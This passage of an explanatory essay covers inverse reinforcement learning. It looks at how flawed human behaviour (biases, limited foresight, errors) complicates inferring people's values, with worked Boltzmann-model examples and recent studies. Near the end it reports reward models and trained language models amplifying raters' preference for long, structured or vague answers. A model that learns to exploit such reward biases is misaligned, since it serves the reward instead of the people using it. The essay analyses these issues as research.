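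To represent temptation, they divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated person walking through a small town to either a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets off for the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker expects that they would give in there, so takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases explains the observed walks.

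In one test the walker ate doughnuts on two of three trips, yet the program estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café. On the other trip, the walker took the long way round, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, but with a margin of error of 7 points that may not be a real majority. The test also compares the program with people's guesses rather than the truth, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The program could discount the doughnuts only because the researchers had built in the normative assumption that giving in to temptation is a bias.

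Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assumed that people are consistent instead of listing their biases. When the goal is known, the ordinary Boltzmann model learns nothing from a person's earlier choices. If someone takes a longer route to work four days running, it still expects the shortest route on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

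P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. Under the model, a person is likely to have a fairly good way of playing and to stick to it, including its quirks.

They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing in each of three kitchens. The new model, which adjusted to each player during a game of under three minutes, did nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on human recordings.

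However, the researchers gave the model the game's reward and left inferring unknown rewards to later work. Their result still casts doubt on the ordinary model. If that model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, there is little reason to trust the rewards it infers.

Errors can also help an observer infer what people value. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which is better but not by how much. If people follow the Boltzmann model and β is known to be 1, a 60–40 split in choices implies a gap in value of 0.405, and a 90–10 split implies a gap of 2.2.

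Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit with simulated drivers, each of whom had one of four possible sets of priorities. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into a gap in the traffic whatever their priorities, so their driving revealed almost nothing about them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching the three-step planners gave as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

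People's values can be inferred from flawed behaviour only if the observer's model of their errors is right. When Chan and colleagues used the Boltzmann model, which treats biased people as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than making none. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than the Boltzmann model. The study used only simulated people, because nobody knows real people's true rewards well enough to check the inferences.

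### How far a wrong model misleads

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model identifies the best actions for someone who doesn't follow that model. If the person has some chance of taking each available action, it does so if and only if their most frequent action in each situation is the best one.

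A majority vote succeeds under the same condition, so idiosyncratic errors do no harm here, but shared ones mislead the inference.

For the harder aim of ranking every possible policy correctly, and not just finding the best action, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. Even finding the best action is out of reach in general if the researcher is wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards or about what the person's actions lead to. The standard models also don't guarantee that a reward inferred in one environment will identify the best actions in another that works differently. This is a serious limitation, because using a reward in new situations is one of the main reasons for inferring it instead of cloning the person's behaviour.

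Skalse and Abate's results do not distinguish a slightly wrong answer from a disastrous one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that the error can be enormous in the worst case. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Such a case is unlikely to arise by chance, because the construction changes the person's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions.

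They also prove a more hopeful result:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward, where θ* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one. On the right, π* is the person's real behaviour, π̃ is the model of it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Halving the divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the squared error. The constant c comes from a condition on the behaviour. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, it must not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

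The guarantee can also be very loose. One formula gives an upper limit on the divergence when the researcher has the wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much future rewards count. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the limit is 640, while the divergence between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split is only 0.08. A limit this high rules out almost nothing, so the experiments are better evidence.

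In one of them, ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position. People misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could easily have inferred the wrong position. The researchers trained a behaviour clone on the players' runs to represent human behaviour. They inferred the pad's position using a series of models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the clone itself. The error shrank as the models got closer to the clone.

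This suggests a use for faithful clones, since a model that reproduces people's mistakes can help an observer correct for them. But the experiment estimates only one number, and Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, so they set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The pad's position was also easy to check, unlike a person's values.

### Recent attempts to separate wants from errors

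*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people as planning only a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Its system learns several policies that share one reward but look different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. They report that the reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the gain probably came from a better account of how people plan and doesn't show that the method recovered their aims any better.

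Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer can tell that someone is biased. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then treats it exactly as an unbiased user would treat an option that succeeds 75% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two users apart, however long they watch.

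An observer can test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For instance, a user who mistakes some successes for failures, but never the reverse, perceives every forced failure correctly and reacts as an unbiased user would. Game designers could easily run such a test, but few people would let an experimenter make their job applications fail.

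People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that behaviour stays fixed. A chess player who stops taking poisoned pawns has probably gained skill rather than changed goals. In games, such changes may help to identify mistakes, because players tend to abandon moves once they understand that those moves defeat their own aims.

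### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Chess researchers can identify a blunder because chess has an agreed goal and an engine to judge moves, but there is no equivalent of either for values. Correcting human moral judgements the way ChessBench corrected human moves would require a judge that everyone accepted as better than the people in the data.

The difference matters most for bad behaviour that isn't a mistake. A blunder defeats the player's aim, but a player who sabotages a team may be doing what they want. A perfect inference method would infer that this player values sabotage, and a system that served those values would help the player sabotage the team. Better data on what players want would not remove this flaw. Ramming in *Forza*'s career mode was reportedly similar, since it helped those drivers win.

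To reject the saboteur's aim, someone has to decide that the teammates' interests count too, and how much. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. This question does not arise in chess because both players have accepted that one of them will lose. Some habits that do not help a player are conventions that work because others follow them, so they are neither errors nor offences.

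A majority vote can also have a worse effect on values than on chess. It removes prejudices held by scattered individuals but strengthens any that most people share. Suppose that 60% of the managers in a set of records choose the man when a man and a woman are equally qualified. A clone sampling at a low temperature would choose the man even more often. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, choosing the man has a value 0.405 higher than choosing the woman. The records don't show whether the managers would defend that preference or be ashamed of it.

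The comparison holds for the mathematics of copying, which is the same for words as for chess moves and applies to prejudice as it does to any other pattern. The limits on inferring rewards also apply to any kind of behaviour. Chess is an unusually easy case, so a method that cannot separate players' aims from their errors is unlikely to separate people's values from their mistakes. Success in chess would be weaker evidence about whether the method works for values, because it might depend on players having an agreed goal.

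### Judges who also err

Besides copying, developers of language models ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on their choices. The usual formula, which T-REX also uses for ranked runs, is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so the raters' errors become part of the reward.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model gives the longer answer 0.405 more reward, so it always ranks that answer higher. Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the preference further. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 57. A model that initially gave long answers half the time would end up giving them 98% of the time.

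*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences in real reward models and language models used as judges. The models favoured more structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. Across all the features studied, including vagueness and jargon, their preferences conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of evaluations.

The researchers traced the problem to the training data, where these features were unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. The models seem to have turned a slight pattern in people's choices into a stronger preference that most people don't share. The fault is therefore partly inherited and partly a product of training. Because the study treats the majority of human judges as correct, it cannot detect a bias that most people have.

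*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a perspective article that draws on other studies, reports that language models show many of the same cognitive biases as people in classic psychology tasks, often in exaggerated form. Alignment training has reduced overt bias, and newer models easily pass many standard tests for it. However, the training does not appear to affect covert bias, which continues to grow as models get larger.

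The article suggests that training on human preferences may itself spread bias. This is plausible because raters can mark down a prejudice they recognise but are likely to overlook one they share. But the evidence on covert bias doesn't establish that raters are the cause, since the models had already learned from human text before anyone rated their answers.
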